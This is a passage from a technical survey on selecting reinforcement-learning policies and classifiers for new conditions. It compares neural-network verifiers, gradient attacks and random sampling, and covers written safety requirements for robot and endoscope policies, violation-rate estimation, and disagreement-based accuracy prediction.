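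Transformers are harder to verify because their attention layers multiply quantities that both depend on the input, then apply a softmax, which uses exponentials to turn scores into weights that add up to 1. Fixing every ReLU does not make the network linear, so the verifier has to approximate the attention operations. The transformers in this benchmark have only two or three layers and three attention heads, and their designers simplified them to make verification easier.

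However, the success rates exaggerate the difference. The transformer benchmark excludes queries that a simple bounding method could already prove, and the tools had 100 seconds for each remaining query, compared with about 20 minutes for each VGGNet16 query. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer queries, but the benchmark is poorly suited to exposing false proofs because it also excludes images on which an attack found an error. On two other benchmarks, ACT received ten penalties for incorrect answers or missing counterexamples.

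To compute the PDT for two image-based policies, a verifier must compare them over every image in $\Psi$. Many more ReLUs can switch over that whole domain than under small changes to an image. Proofs about small image changes in a network with 138 million parameters therefore do not show that the selection method would work at that size.

### Rounding and disputed answers

Because a deployed network rounds after each calculation, its output can depend on the order of operations. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, representable numbers near 100 million are 8 apart, so adding 1 to 100 million leaves it unchanged. As a result, 100 million + 1 − 100 million gives 0, while 100 million − 100 million + 1 gives 1. So two processors that add a network's terms in different orders can produce slightly different outputs.

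This caused a problem for the contest's scoring. Suppose that a network's output never exceeds 1.99995 and a query asks whether it can reach 2. One tool correctly proves that it cannot. Earlier contests accepted counterexamples that missed the conditions by a small tolerance, which in effect changed the question, so another tool could submit an input with output 1.99995 and also count as correct. This is why the 2026 rule on counterexamples is stricter. Ladner and colleagues now run each submitted input through one fixed program, but they acknowledge that this program also rounds and that extremely close cases may still depend on that rounding.

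An engineer who checks a SAT answer should likewise use the software that will run the deployed policies. An UNSAT answer depends on the verifier being correct, which is not guaranteed. In the contest's main track, NeuralSAT received 94 penalties for incorrect answers or missing counterexamples, nnenum received 58 and α,β-CROWN received one. Some of these may have come from ordinary programming errors rather than rounding. Running a second verifier on the UNSAT query closest to each PDT would add one query per pair and catch some of these mistakes. The contest's organisers hope eventually to require proofs of UNSAT that a separate program can check.

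### Gradient attacks in place of the verifier

All this computation produces a single PDT for each pair of policies. To see whether a search that takes less computation would be enough, Amir and colleagues replaced the verifier with gradient attacks and left the rest of the selection process unchanged.

A gradient attack starts from some input and calculates how a small change to each value would affect the distance between the two networks. It then moves every value in the direction that increases the distance, and returns any value that has left the input domain to the nearest bound. The researchers used three versions:

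1. The one-step attack, known as the fast gradient sign method, moves once.
2. The iterated attack, known as projected gradient descent or PGD, repeats the move many times. Each step is $x_{t+1}=[x_t+\eta\,\nabla_x|N_1(x_t)-N_2(x_t)|]_\Psi$, where $\eta$ is the step size and the brackets mean returning the result to $\Psi$.
3. The constrained attack handles the c-distance, which counts only inputs where both outputs have the same sign. To search for inputs where neither output is positive, it maximizes

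$$|N_1(x)-N_2(x)|-\lambda_1\max(0,N_1(x))-\lambda_2\max(0,N_2(x)).$$

The last two terms penalize outputs with the wrong sign. The attack alternates between improving the input and adjusting the weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$.

An attack measures the distance between two outputs by running both networks on an actual input, so for the absolute difference, its estimate can be too low but never too high. It can be too low because the attack can stop at an input from which no small move increases the distance. This can happen with the two networks in the earlier binary search, whose distance is $\max(0,x-2)$ for $x$ between −10 and 10, and whose PDT is 8. An attack that starts at the midpoint, $x=0$, finds a slope of zero and stays there, so it estimates a distance of 0. If it started at $x=5$, it would climb to $x=10$ and find the correct distance of 8.

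The researchers tested the attacks on the four pools of policies. Each pool has 120 pairs.

| Attack | Pool | Pairs matching the verifier | Estimate too low | One sign not found | Rules that kept a bad policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step | Aurora, 400-step episodes | 111 | 9 | 0 | none |
| One-step | Aurora, 50-step episodes | 70 | 50 | 0 | MAX |
| Iterated | Aurora, 50-step episodes | 104 | 16 | 0 | MAX |
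| Constrained | Cartpole | 56 | 61 | 3 | all three |
| Constrained | Mountain Car | 38 | 35 | 47 | all three |

A selection can be correct even when many distances are wrong. In the short-episode Aurora pool, the one-step attack underestimated the distance for 42% of pairs, but PERCENTILE and COMBINED still kept only good policies. Each disagreement score in the first round averages 15 distances, and errors that affect all the candidates similarly do not change their order. MAX is more sensitive to errors because it depends on the single largest gap between neighbouring scores. It kept a bad policy even with the iterated attack, which underestimated only 13% of pairs.

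The failures on Cartpole and Mountain Car all involve the c-distance. For 47 of the Mountain Car pairs, the attack did not find inputs for both sign conditions, so it could not calculate the measure as defined. These results are evidence that the constrained attack was weak, but they are weaker evidence about how an attack would do with a measure that is easier to search.

The stopping rule may also have contributed. In the Aurora and Cartpole runs that kept bad policies, the procedure stopped once no disagreement score exceeded 2. An attack that underestimates distances produces lower scores, so the procedure stops sooner and leaves more candidates. The researchers did not separate this effect from errors in the ranking. They could have done so by rerunning the selection with the attack's distances until as many policies remained as with the verifier's.

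### Random samples and ensemble variance

In another test, Amir and colleagues drew 1,000 random inputs from the OOD domain, ran every policy on them and used the distances between their outputs to estimate each PDT. This takes very little compute, since each policy runs only once per input and comparing two policies then requires only subtraction. A pool of 16 policies needs 16,000 network evaluations, and a pool of 100 needs 100,000. The next table lists the candidates that remained after selection.

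| Pool | PERCENTILE | MAX | COMBINED | Kept a bad candidate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 6, 7, 9 | 7 | 7, 9 | no |
| Aurora, 400-step episodes | 20, 27, 28 | 20, 22, 27, 28 | 20, 22, 27, 28 | no |
| Arithmetic | 6, 8, 10 | 1, 5, 6, 8, 10 | 1, 5, 6, 8, 10 | no |
| Aurora, 50-step episodes | 7, 15, 16 | 7, 9, 11, 16 | 7, 16 | yes, under some rules |
| Mountain Car | 1, 5, 8 | all but 4, 12, 14, 15 | 1, 5, 6, 8, 9, 10, 13 | yes, under some rules |

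On three of the five pools, sampling kept only good candidates under every rule. On Cartpole, it chose the same policies as the verifier under PERCENTILE and COMBINED. On the arithmetic task, MAX and COMBINED kept all five good networks and removed all five bad ones, though this pool was unusually easy to sort.

Sampling clearly failed on Mountain Car. MAX removed only four policies, including two good ones, 4 and 15, that it kept when the verifier supplied the distances, so at least two of the four bad policies must have remained. In the short-episode Aurora pool, policies 7, 9 and 16 are good, so the bad survivors must be 11, 15 or both.

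The researchers trace part of the Mountain Car failure to the c-distance. For more than a third of the pairs, neither policy gave a negative output on any of the 1,000 samples, so one of the two required measurements was missing. A verifier avoids this problem because it searches directly for inputs that meet the condition.

The chance of missing a region depends on its size. If a fraction $p$ of the domain meets a condition, then $n$ random samples include at least one such input with probability

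$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

A set of 1,000 random samples has a 63% chance of hitting a region that fills 0.1% of the domain and a 10% chance of hitting one that fills 0.01%. A million samples would almost certainly hit the smaller region. But hitting a region is easier than finding the largest distance within it. If that distance occurs in a corner where all 30 of Aurora's inputs are in the top tenth of their ranges, each random sample has a $10^{-30}$ chance of landing there, so no practical number of samples would be enough. Gradient attacks can reach such corners by following slopes.

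The last substitute used ensemble variance, which measures how much the outputs of a group of policies vary on the same input. On Cartpole, Amir and colleagues formed all 560 groups of three policies, ran them on 10,000 random OOD inputs and looked for the group with the lowest variance. That group included policy 8, which was bad.

This result does not show that sampling was the problem, since 1,000 samples were enough to select good Cartpole policies with the usual procedure. The variance test also changed how disagreement was measured and how policies were chosen. A disagreement score compares each policy with the whole pool, whereas the lowest-variance group needs only three policies that resemble each other. With 560 groups to choose from, a bad policy has many chances to be in a group that happens to agree. The researchers also tested this method on only one pool.

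### A stronger test of the cheap methods

Amir and colleagues conclude that verification is crucial in their setting. Their results favour it, since the verifier's distances led to good survivors in all five full pools under every removal rule, and none of the substitutes did. Someone without OOD data also cannot easily tell when a substitute has kept a bad policy. But the substitutes received little computing time, and the description of the gradient attacks mentions only one starting point, the midpoint of the domain.

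A thorough search would be easiest on the Mountain Car pool, where the methods that use less computation did worst. Its policies have two inputs, so a grid with 1,000 values for each would cover the domain with a million points, spaced 0.0033 apart in position and 0.0005 apart in velocity. Each policy needs about 1,200 multiplications per point, so a modern processor could evaluate it on the whole grid in seconds. The grid would very likely find inputs for both sign conditions whenever those inputs fill more than a tiny fraction of the domain, but it would not prove that no larger distance exists.

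Some of the researchers' verification queries ran for hours, so a fair comparison on the other tasks would give every method the same computing time. Comparing two Cartpole policies takes about 1,300 multiplications per input. At a billion multiplications per second, one minute is enough for about 45 million inputs, 45,000 times as many as the researchers used.

The attacks should also start from many places. When the designers of the vision transformer benchmark wanted to remove images with findable errors, they ran PGD for 100 steps from each of 1,000 starting points, as Ladner and colleagues report. The contest also included two tools whose results show what different kinds of search can find:

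| Benchmark | Inputs | Counterexamples, α,β-CROWN | Counterexamples, SuperSimple | Counterexamples, SobolBox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 47 | 38 | 42 |
| Cersyve | 2 to 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| SafeNLP, a sentence classifier | 30 | 662 | 662 | 203 |

SuperSimple looks for counterexamples with a PGD attack. SobolBox spreads sample points evenly through the input range and then improves the most promising ones, without using the network's internal structure. SobolBox did better than SuperSimple on ACAS Xu but much worse on SafeNLP, where a shorter time limit may also have hurt its results. The selection experiments follow a similar pattern. On Cartpole, which has four inputs, sampling did better than the attack. In the first Aurora pool, where the policies have 30 inputs, the iterated attack matched the verifier on most pairs.

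An engineer can run both kinds of search and keep the larger distance for each pair. Neither search can overestimate an absolute difference, so the larger estimate is always closer to the true PDT. A good comparison would also report how far each estimate fell short, since an error of 1 and an error of 50 affect the scores very differently.

Even a strong attack can miss counterexamples that a verifier finds. SoundnessBench, another part of the contest, contains counterexamples that its designers hid from standard attacks. α,β-CROWN found 45 of them and SuperSimple found none. Counterexamples are usually easier to find in networks that weren't designed to defeat attacks. Across the main track, SuperSimple found 1,007 and α,β-CROWN found 1,182. But these queries only test whether a violation exists, while estimating a PDT requires finding an input close to the worst one.

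Searches that take less compute can also reduce the verifier's work. If a search finds a distance of $\hat d$ between two policies, the engineer can query the verifier for an input that gives at least $\hat d+\varepsilon$. An UNSAT answer confirms the estimate to within $\varepsilon$ with one query. A SAT answer supplies an input with a larger distance, from which the search can continue. In the short-episode Aurora pool, the iterated attack matched the verifier on 104 of 120 pairs. With the search limit and precision used above, those pairs would need one query each and the other 16 at most seven each, for a total of at most 216 queries instead of 720.

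If the pool is too large even for that, the engineer could select with faster searches and verify only the survivors. Three survivors form only three pairs to verify, whether the original pool had 16 candidates or 100. If the verifier finds a much larger distance between two survivors than the search did, the selection relied on a bad estimate and the engineer should repeat it with a stronger search. This check would show whether the remaining policies agree throughout the domain, but it would not recover good policies that the faster search had wrongly removed.

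## Selecting by written requirements instead of agreement

An engineer can write down what a policy must never do and discard every candidate for which the verifier finds a violation, rather than compare candidates with each other. With $k$ candidates and $m$ requirements, this takes at most $km$ queries, and fewer if the engineer stops checking a policy after its first violation.

*Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems* (Amir, Corsi and colleagues, 2022) applied this approach to 780 policies for Turtlebot, a small wheeled robot that has to reach a target without a map. Each policy receives the target's distance and direction, and seven distance readings from a lidar, a laser sensor whose beams point 30° apart. It can move forward or turn 30° left or right.

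### Turning "do not crash" into queries

Turtlebot turns on the spot, so it can hit an obstacle only by moving forward. The three collision requirements therefore forbid moving forward when an obstacle is close in one of three directions: straight ahead, 30° to the left or 30° to the right. Each query puts an upper bound on the reading in the obstacle's direction and lower bounds on the other readings, so that the robot has room to turn. It also keeps the target some distance away, so that the robot has a reason to move. If $y_F$, $y_L$ and $y_R$ are the policy's scores for forward, left and right, the unwanted output is

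$$y_F\ge y_L+\mu \quad\text{and}\quad y_F\ge y_R+\mu .$$

The check counts a violation only if the forward action's score beats the others by the margin $\mu$. But the robot takes the highest-scoring action however small its lead, so a policy can pass the check and still drive into an obstacle. Setting $\mu=0$ would make the check count these cases too.

A robot that only spins never collides, so the other three requirements forbid endless turning. One forbids alternating between left and right turns. A left turn followed by a right turn returns the robot to its starting position with the same readings, and because the policy is deterministic, it would repeat the two turns forever. The other two requirements forbid full circles of twelve turns, one to the left and one to the right. The queries leave at least one direction free, because a robot blocked on all sides can only turn.

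These queries cover several decisions, so each one contains a copy of the policy for every step. The copies must receive consistent readings, or the verifier could invent different surroundings for each step and report loops that no arena could cause. Amir, Corsi and colleagues prevent this with a sliding window. Number the beams 1 to 7 from left to right, and let $r_{t,i}$ be the reading of beam $i$ at step $t$. After a left turn of 30°, each beam points where its left neighbour pointed before, so

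$$r_{t+1,i}=r_{t,i-1}\quad\text{for } i=2,\dots,7,$$

and only $r_{t+1,1}$ is new. A full circle has only twelve directions, so twelve steps involve twelve different readings instead of 84. Most multi-step queries need a model of the environment, but this one needs only geometry because the robot stays in place. For the same reason, it cannot detect a robot that drives around the same pillar forever.

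### Two survivors out of 780

The researchers trained policies with three reinforcement-learning algorithms (DDQN, Reinforce and PPO), using 52 seeds for each. They kept five versions from each run, saved at different stages of training. All 780 policies reached the target in at least 96% of attempts. The table gives the results, with the number of checks in brackets.

| Algorithm | Collision violations (780) | Alternating-loop violations (260) | Full-circle violations (520) | Full-circle timeouts (520) |
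|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDQN | 765 | 260 | 112 | 270 |
| Reinforce | 761 | 260 | 125 | 113 |
| PPO | 600 | 217 | 52 | 62 |

In total, 752 policies violated at least one collision requirement, and only two passed all six checks. Both were trained with PPO, since every DDQN and Reinforce policy violated the alternating-loop requirement. There were 2,126 collision violations, so at least 622 policies violated all three collision requirements. A success rate of 96% was therefore a poor indicator of whether a policy could drive into an obstacle that it had detected.

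About 450 of the 1,560 full-circle queries timed out, and a timeout does not prove that a policy meets the requirement. Amir, Corsi and colleagues do not say whether any of the two survivors' passes were timeouts. An engineer could easily settle this by allowing far more time for each query, because the two policies have only four full-circle queries between them.

The researchers also used gradient attacks to search for collision violations and found 1,421 of the 2,126. The attacks found nothing in the other 919 of the 2,340 collision checks, and counting those as passes would have been wrong in 705 cases. Missed violations are more serious here than in a comparison between policies, where errors of similar size can leave the ranking unchanged. Still, when an attack does find a violation, the policy can be rejected without running the verifier.

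A policy can also pass by turning away from obstacles long before it needs to, but it may then take long detours. To choose between the two remaining policies, the researchers measured what they call bravery, which depends on how close an obstacle can be before a policy stops driving towards it. An engineer can measure this by varying the distance in the forward query to find the smallest one at which the verifier still finds a forward move. The braver policy is preferable if it also passes the collision requirements, because it may find shorter paths.

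More training did not always help. The researchers compared the five saved versions of each run and found policies that satisfied a full-circle requirement at one stage but violated it later. This happened 21 times for DDQN, 10 times for Reinforce and 8 times for PPO. An engineer should therefore verify the exact version they will deploy. Earlier versions are also worth adding to the pool, since they need no further training.

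Finally, Amir, Corsi and colleagues ran policies on a physical Turtlebot and confirmed that the ones their method had rejected were flawed. They give no counts, so it is unclear how often the rejected policies failed or how much better the two remaining policies performed.

### When a whole pool fails

Since a requirement sets an absolute standard, it can reject every candidate. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning and Formal Verification for Safe Colonoscopy Navigation* (Corsi, Marzari and colleagues, 2023) reports this result for policies that steer a simulated endoscope through the colon. Each policy receives the camera image as a 4-by-4 grid of brightness values and chooses between up, down, left, right and straight ahead. A bright edge usually means that the endoscope is close to the colon wall, so the four requirements, one for each edge of the image, forbid steering towards an edge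 when it is bright.

The researchers compared standard PPO with a constrained version. During training, the constrained version also counts a cost of 1 for every step in which the endoscope touches the wall, and tries to keep the expected total cost below a limit $d$. It does this by optimizing

$$J_r-\lambda\,(J_C-d),$$

where $J_r$ is the expected reward, $J_C$ the expected cost and $\lambda$ a weight that grows while the cost is above the limit. After training on the hardest of four colon models, the researchers selected the best 300 policies for each method and checked them with the verifier VeriNet.

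| Training method | Violate "up" | Violate "down" | Violate "left" | Violate "right" | Pass all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard PPO | 300 | 246 | 80 | 167 | 0 |
| Constrained PPO | 221 | 198 | 53 | 161 | 3 |

All 300 standard policies could steer upwards towards a bright wall, so choosing among seeds could not fix the problem. Corsi and colleagues suggest that this situation rarely arose in training. Changing the training produced three acceptable policies. Making the policies safer did not clearly worsen their performance. One of the three took a shorter path than the standard policy in three of the four simulated colon models.

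Only 3 in 300 policies were acceptable, so a small pool would probably have contained none. At that rate, a pool of 16 has about a 15% chance of including at least one. Policies that passed some of the four requirements also seem to have been less likely to pass the others. If the results for each requirement were independent, about ten constrained policies should have passed all four. Policies biased toward one direction could produce this pattern, since each would tend to avoid three of the violations and commit the fourth.

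Even these three policies are safe only in the situations the requirements cover. The input conditions treat brightness from 0 to 0.6 as clear and from 0.8 to 1 as wall, so they don't cover a value of 0.7. They also cover only one bright edge at a time, so an image in which the top and left edges are both bright falls outside all four requirements. A sharp bend could plausibly produce such an image.

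### Counting violations to rank failing policies

If every candidate fails, a yes-or-no verdict cannot show which one is least bad. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, propose ranking policies by their violation rate, the share of the inputs covered by a requirement that violate it:

$$\mathrm{VR}=\frac{\text{volume of violating inputs}}{\text{volume of inputs the requirement covers}}.$$

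Their exact method uses the verifier to check whether a range contains a violating input and whether it contains a safe one. If it contains both, the method cuts the range in half and repeats the checks on each half.

For example, suppose the toy policy from the first section must push left at every position from 1 to 4. Its output is $2x-6$ beyond position 2, so it violates the requirement from 3 onwards, and the true violation rate is one third. The first cut is at 2.5, and the verifier proves that the left half is safe. The right half is mixed, so the method cuts it at 3.25. Everything from 3.25 to 4 violates the requirement, while the part from 2.5 to 3.25 is still mixed, so the violation rate is between 25% and 50%. Another cut, at 2.875, narrows this to between 25% and 37.5%.

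Exact counting is harder than finding a single violation. It took more than three hours on networks with two inputs and 64 ReLUs, and did not finish within 24 hours on networks with five inputs. Marzari and colleagues therefore also give an approximate method, CountingProVe. It repeatedly splits the input range so that about half of the known violations lie on each side, and keeps one side at random. Once the remaining piece is small enough, it counts exactly and scales the result back up to the full range. Each run's estimate is multiplied by $2^{-\beta}$, which keeps the probability of overestimating the true rate below $2^{-\beta}$. The lowest of $t$ independent estimates is therefore too high with probability below $2^{-\beta t}$. With $\beta=0.02$ and $t=350$, that is $2^{-7}$, or less than 1%. Counting safe inputs in the same way gives an upper bound on the violation rate.

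The intervals are often too wide to rank networks. In ACAS Xu, 34 of the 45 aircraft networks violate one particular requirement, and Marzari and colleagues report intervals for five of these networks. One interval runs from 0.45% to 5.01% and another from 2.35% to 5.22%, and all five overlap. Each took about four hours to compute.

Random sampling would be a better way to estimate the violation rate. The rate is an average over the input range, so a million uniform samples estimate it to within about 0.16 percentage points with 99% confidence, and a small network can process a million inputs in seconds. The verifier is more useful when the rate is close to zero, because sampling can't prove that there are no violations.

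Newer methods aim to show where the violations are. Marzari, Bicego and colleagues (2025), in *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds*, describe RF-ProVe, which uses decision trees to propose boxes that seem to contain only violating inputs, then tests each box with fresh samples. If all of

$$n\ge\frac{\ln\delta}{\ln R}$$

samples violate the requirement, then at least a share $R$ of the box does so, with confidence $1-\delta$. For 99% of the box and 99% confidence, this takes 459 samples. In the survey by Marzari and colleagues, an exact method needed 6,352 seconds to map the violating region of an aircraft-avoidance network. RF-ProVe covered 90.5% of that region in 0.3 seconds, with an error of 0.06%. An engineer could inspect the resulting boxes and judge whether the robot is likely to meet such situations.

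### Whether violations matter in use

A verifier may reject a policy because of an input that the robot will never meet, such as one from an unreachable state. In *Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) tested how much violations matter by starting policies close to violations that a verifier had found.

Their first task was a grid world with random obstacles, where the policy knows its position only approximately. They tested 25 policies, five versions from each of five seeds, for about 120,000 steps each. None collided, but the verifier found violations for every seed, covering 0.05% to 0.09% of the input domain. When the policies started near those inputs, 1.1% to 2.1% of the runs ended in a collision.

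If the 120,000 steps had been spread evenly over the domain, between 60 and 108 of them would have landed on a violation. None did, so ordinary episodes must visit these inputs much less often than their share of the domain would suggest. This also weakens the researchers' claim that verification found violations that random sampling could not, because 10,000 inputs drawn uniformly from the domain would very probably have included some.

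The effect was much larger for policies that steer a robot with 15 lidar readings:

| Seed | Collisions in ordinary runs | Collisions when started near its own violations | Collisions when started near seed 0's violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 23% | – |
| 1 | 1% | 17% | 2% |
| 2 | 2% | 21% | 2% |
| 3 | 1% | 20% | 3% |
| 4 | 1% | 19% | 1% |

Violations clearly marked dangerous situations, but about four in five runs that started near a violation still avoided a collision. Rejecting every policy with a violation is therefore cautious, and would have left no candidates here. An engineer needs a model of the environment to find out how often a policy would fail from realistic starting states. *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2022) presents a method that can use such a model to give an upper bound on the probability of reaching a failure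 state.

The last column shows that the dangerous situations differed from seed to seed. This is encouraging for selection, because one seed may be safe where another is not. It also fits the hypothesis that failing policies fail in different ways. But a disagreement score based on the worst case might not help in a pool like this one, because every policy has its own small violating regions, and one such region is enough to give it a high disagreement score against all the others.

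The regions where a policy violated the requirements also moved during training. In the grid world, Corsi and colleagues mapped the violation rate cell by cell at several points in the last 60 training updates. The rate rose from 0.001 to 0.034 in one cell and fell from 0.055 to 0.025 in another. Larger networks tended to have more violations. The average rate for robot navigation was 1.7% with two layers of 32 neurons and 4.6% with six layers of 256, although the results for individual networks varied widely. Small networks are also easier to verify, which is another reason to include some in the pool.

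### Choosing between requirements and agreement

Written requirements work best when a forbidden action is easy to recognise from a single observation. In the grid world, each move has a known result and the sensors reveal every neighbouring obstacle, so a short list of requirements covers every possible collision, and a policy that satisfies them all cannot collide. Most tasks have no such list. For example, a requirement that a robot avoid hitting anything its sensors detect doesn't cover a glass door that the sensors miss.

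A requirement can also be wrong. To move a Cartpole cart left without dropping an upright pole, a policy first has to push right for a moment so that the pole leans left. A requirement never to push right near the right-hand edge seems reasonable, but it would reject policies that do this correctly. Comparing candidates avoids this problem. It is also the better choice when correct behaviour is a matter of degree, as with Aurora's exact sending rate.

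When an engineer can both check requirements and measure disagreement, it makes sense to check the requirements first. Checking six requirements on 780 policies takes at most 4,680 queries, while comparing every pair would take about 1.8 million, assuming six queries per pair. The requirements can also remove policies that share a mistake, whereas selecting by agreement would favor them. The engineer can then measure disagreement among the policies that pass, over the whole input domain and not just the situations that the requirements describe. This step needs at least three policies, so the two that passed for Turtlebot needed a further criterion, such as bravery.

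If no policy passes, the results can guide the next round of training. If nearly every policy violates the same requirement, that suggests a gap in the training conditions or the reward, as with the upward movements in the colonoscopy study. If each policy violates different requirements, training more seeds may be enough. Deploying the policy with the lowest violation rate is harder to justify, since the rate does not measure how often the violating inputs will occur.

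Comparing candidates can also suggest new requirements. Someone who knows the task may look at the input on which two policies differ most and see that one output is wrong, even if they would never have thought of the situation. They can turn it into a requirement over a range of similar inputs and check every remaining candidate against it. The Turtlebot and colonoscopy studies did not measure agreement, so they do not show how much combining comparisons with requirements would improve selection.

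## Ranking candidates by disagreement on unlabelled data

Sometimes an engineer has inputs from the new conditions but not the correct answers. A hospital with a new scanner, for instance, may have thousands of images that no doctor has examined. The engineer can run every candidate on these images and count how often each pair disagrees. This takes little computing time, works for networks far too large for a verifier, and needs no guess about input bounds. Nearly all the research on this method concerns classifiers, whose accuracy is the share of inputs they label correctly.

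### When disagreement equals error

Two classifiers that each mislabel a share $\epsilon$ of inputs can disagree on any share from 0 to $2\epsilon$, depending on how often their mistakes coincide. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, found that networks trained on the same data with different seeds disagree on a share close to $\epsilon$. In one experiment, they trained image classifiers on 10,000 photographs from the ten-class CIFAR-10 dataset, varying only the starting weights. The classifiers mislabelled 33.7% of test images on average, and pairs of them disagreed on 30.7%.

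Let $h$ and $h'$ be two independent runs of one training procedure, $X$ an input and $Y$ its correct label. The equality is

$$\mathbb{E}_{h,h'}\big[P(h(X)\ne h'(X))\big]=\mathbb{E}_{h}\big[P(h(X)\ne Y)\big].$$

Jiang and colleagues proved that it holds exactly if the runs are calibrated as a group. Write $\tilde h_k(x)$ for the share of runs that answer $k$ on input $x$. Calibration means that for every class $k$ and every share $q$,

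$$P\big(Y=k \mid \tilde h_k(X)=q\big)=q.$$

So if 80% of runs call each of a set of images a cat, 80% of those images must show cats.

Suppose we have 1,000 images of cats and dogs. Every run classifies 600 of them correctly. On each of the other 400, 80% of runs answer "cat" and 20% answer "dog", so two runs picked at random differ, on average, on $2(0.8)(0.2)=32\%$ of those images, or 128. If the runs are calibrated, 320 of the 400 images show cats and 80 show dogs. On average, a run mislabels 20% of the cats and 80% of the dogs, which is 64 of each, so the disagreement rate and the error rate are both 128 out of 1,000, or 12.8%.

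Suppose that in new conditions the runs answer in the same proportions, but only 200 of the 400 images show cats. Two runs still disagree on 128 images, but each now makes $40+160=200$ errors. Without labels, an engineer would see the same 12.8% disagreement and could not tell from it that the error rate had risen to 20%.

Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, object that this makes the argument circular. Checking calibration on new data requires labels, which the method is meant to avoid, and anyone who has them can measure the error directly. They trained 25 networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on CINIC-10, which adds shrunken photographs of the same classes from another collection. Calibration was worse on CINIC-10. On both datasets, it also deteriorated as they included images with more disagreement, where an estimate of error matters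 most. Test error still rose almost linearly with disagreement, although calibration could not explain why.

Disagreement has a more basic limit as a way to choose a candidate. The equality holds on average over training runs, and each disagreement rate describes a pair of candidates, not either one alone. If two candidates differ on 12.8% of images, both get the same estimated error.

### Agreement-on-the-line

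*Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) used networks of many architectures and also used labelled validation data from the original conditions. Earlier researchers had found that plotting each network's out-of-distribution accuracy against its in-distribution accuracy often gives points close to a line. Baek and colleagues plotted the agreement between pairs of networks in the same way and found nearly the same line. Measuring agreement requires no labels, so an engineer can fit the line with unlabelled data from the new conditions and use it to estimate each network's accuracy there from its validation accuracy.

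The line is straight on the probit scale, which stretches differences near 0% and 100%. If $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard normal variable, then

$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{Agr}_{\mathrm{OOD}}(h,h'))=a\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{Agr}_{\mathrm{ID}}(h,h'))+b,$$
$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{Acc}_{\mathrm{OOD}}(h))=a\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{Acc}_{\mathrm{ID}}(h))+b,$$

with about the same $a$ and $b$ in both. For CIFAR-10 images with artificial snow, the agreements give $a=0.766$ and $b=-0.266$. Take a network with 95% accuracy on ordinary images. Since $\Phi^{-1}(0.95)=1.645$, the formula gives $0.766(1.645)-0.266=0.994$, and $\Phi(0.994)$ is 84.0%. The line fitted to true accuracies gives 83.3%.

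The pattern does not hold for every shift. The next table shows how well the agreement line fits ($R^2$, where 1 is perfect) and the average error, in percentage points, of two estimates of accuracy. ALine-D is the better of the two estimators that Baek and colleagues based on the line.

| New conditions | Fit of agreement line | Error of ALine-D | Error of plain disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1, newly collected photographs | 0.997 | 1.11 | 5.98 |
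| ImageNetV2, newly collected photographs | 0.993 | 2.06 | 6.70 |
| fMoW, satellite images from other years and regions | 0.995 | 1.30 | 8.99 |
| iWildCam, wildlife cameras in new places | 0.424 | 4.95 | 7.35 |
| Camelyon17, tissue images from another hospital | 0.226 | 5.47 | 6.79 |

An engineer can anticipate the breakdown by checking for a poor fit among the agreements, which requires no labels. This was an advance over plain disagreement, at least for the conventional networks in these tests (foundation models are a separate case).

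The method helps less when all the candidates validate equally well. When the line holds, Baek and colleagues recommend the network with the highest in-distribution accuracy. But on the snow images, in-distribution accuracies of 95.0% and 95.2% would translate into 84.0% and 84.4%, a gap smaller than ALine-D's average error of 1.32 points there. If the line holds closely, candidates with similar validation scores will also perform similarly on the shifted data, so the choice hardly matters. Otherwise, candidates with the same validation score may differ widely on the shifted data, and the recommended rule cannot separate them. Fitting the line also requires networks that vary in quality, which can come from a single training run. Networks saved at intervals during one run gave average errors of 2.19 points on CIFAR-10.1 and 3.61 on ImageNetV2.

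ALine-D does use each candidate's own behaviour on the new inputs. Combining the two formulas above gives, for every pair, the average of the two unknown accuracies on the probit scale:

$$\tfrac12\big(w_i+w_j\big)=\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{Agr}_{\mathrm{OOD}}(h_i,h_j))+a\Big(\tfrac12(v_i+v_j)-\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{Agr}_{\mathrm{ID}}(h_i,h_j))\Big),$$

where $v_i$ and $w_i$ are candidate $i$'s in-distribution and OOD accuracies on that scale. With $k$ candidates there are $k(k-1)/2$ such equations, and ALine-D finds the $w_i$ that fit them best. Suppose all candidates have the same in-distribution accuracy and every pair agrees equally often in-distribution. The last term is then a constant, and solving the equations ranks candidates by their average agreement with the others on the new inputs, on the probit scale. For near-equals, then, ALine-D amounts to an average-case version of the disagreement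 score, and it depends on the same hypothesis that good candidates resemble each other.

### How agreement compares with other predictors

Most early tests of such methods used artificial corruptions like snow and blur. In *ODP-Bench*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) compared ten methods on 29 datasets with many kinds of shift, using 1,444 trained classifiers. For each dataset, they measured the rank correlation between each method's scores and the classifiers' true accuracies, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. They called a method effective on a dataset if the correlation exceeded 0.7. The averages and counts below are calculated from their results for each dataset.

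| Method | What it measures | Average rank correlation | Datasets above 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholded confidence (ATC) | share of answers above a confidence level set on validation data | 0.68 | 19 of 29 |
| Agreement-on-the-line | agreement between candidates | 0.67 | 20 of 29 |
| Thresholded optimal transport (COTT) | mismatch between predicted labels and validation labels | 0.59 | 18 of 29 |
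| Neighbourhood invariance | whether answers survive small edits to an image | 0.51 | 15 of 27 |
| Nuclear norm | confidence and variety of answers | 0.46 | 7 of 29 |

Agreement was effective on more datasets than any other method, but its correlation was −0.64 on Camelyon17 and −0.53 on CheXpert, a chest X-ray dataset whose test set contained only ill women. An engineer who trusted the ranking on either dataset would have tended to choose worse classifiers. On each of the three datasets built around a misleading association, such as one between hair colour and sex, at most one of the ten methods was effective.

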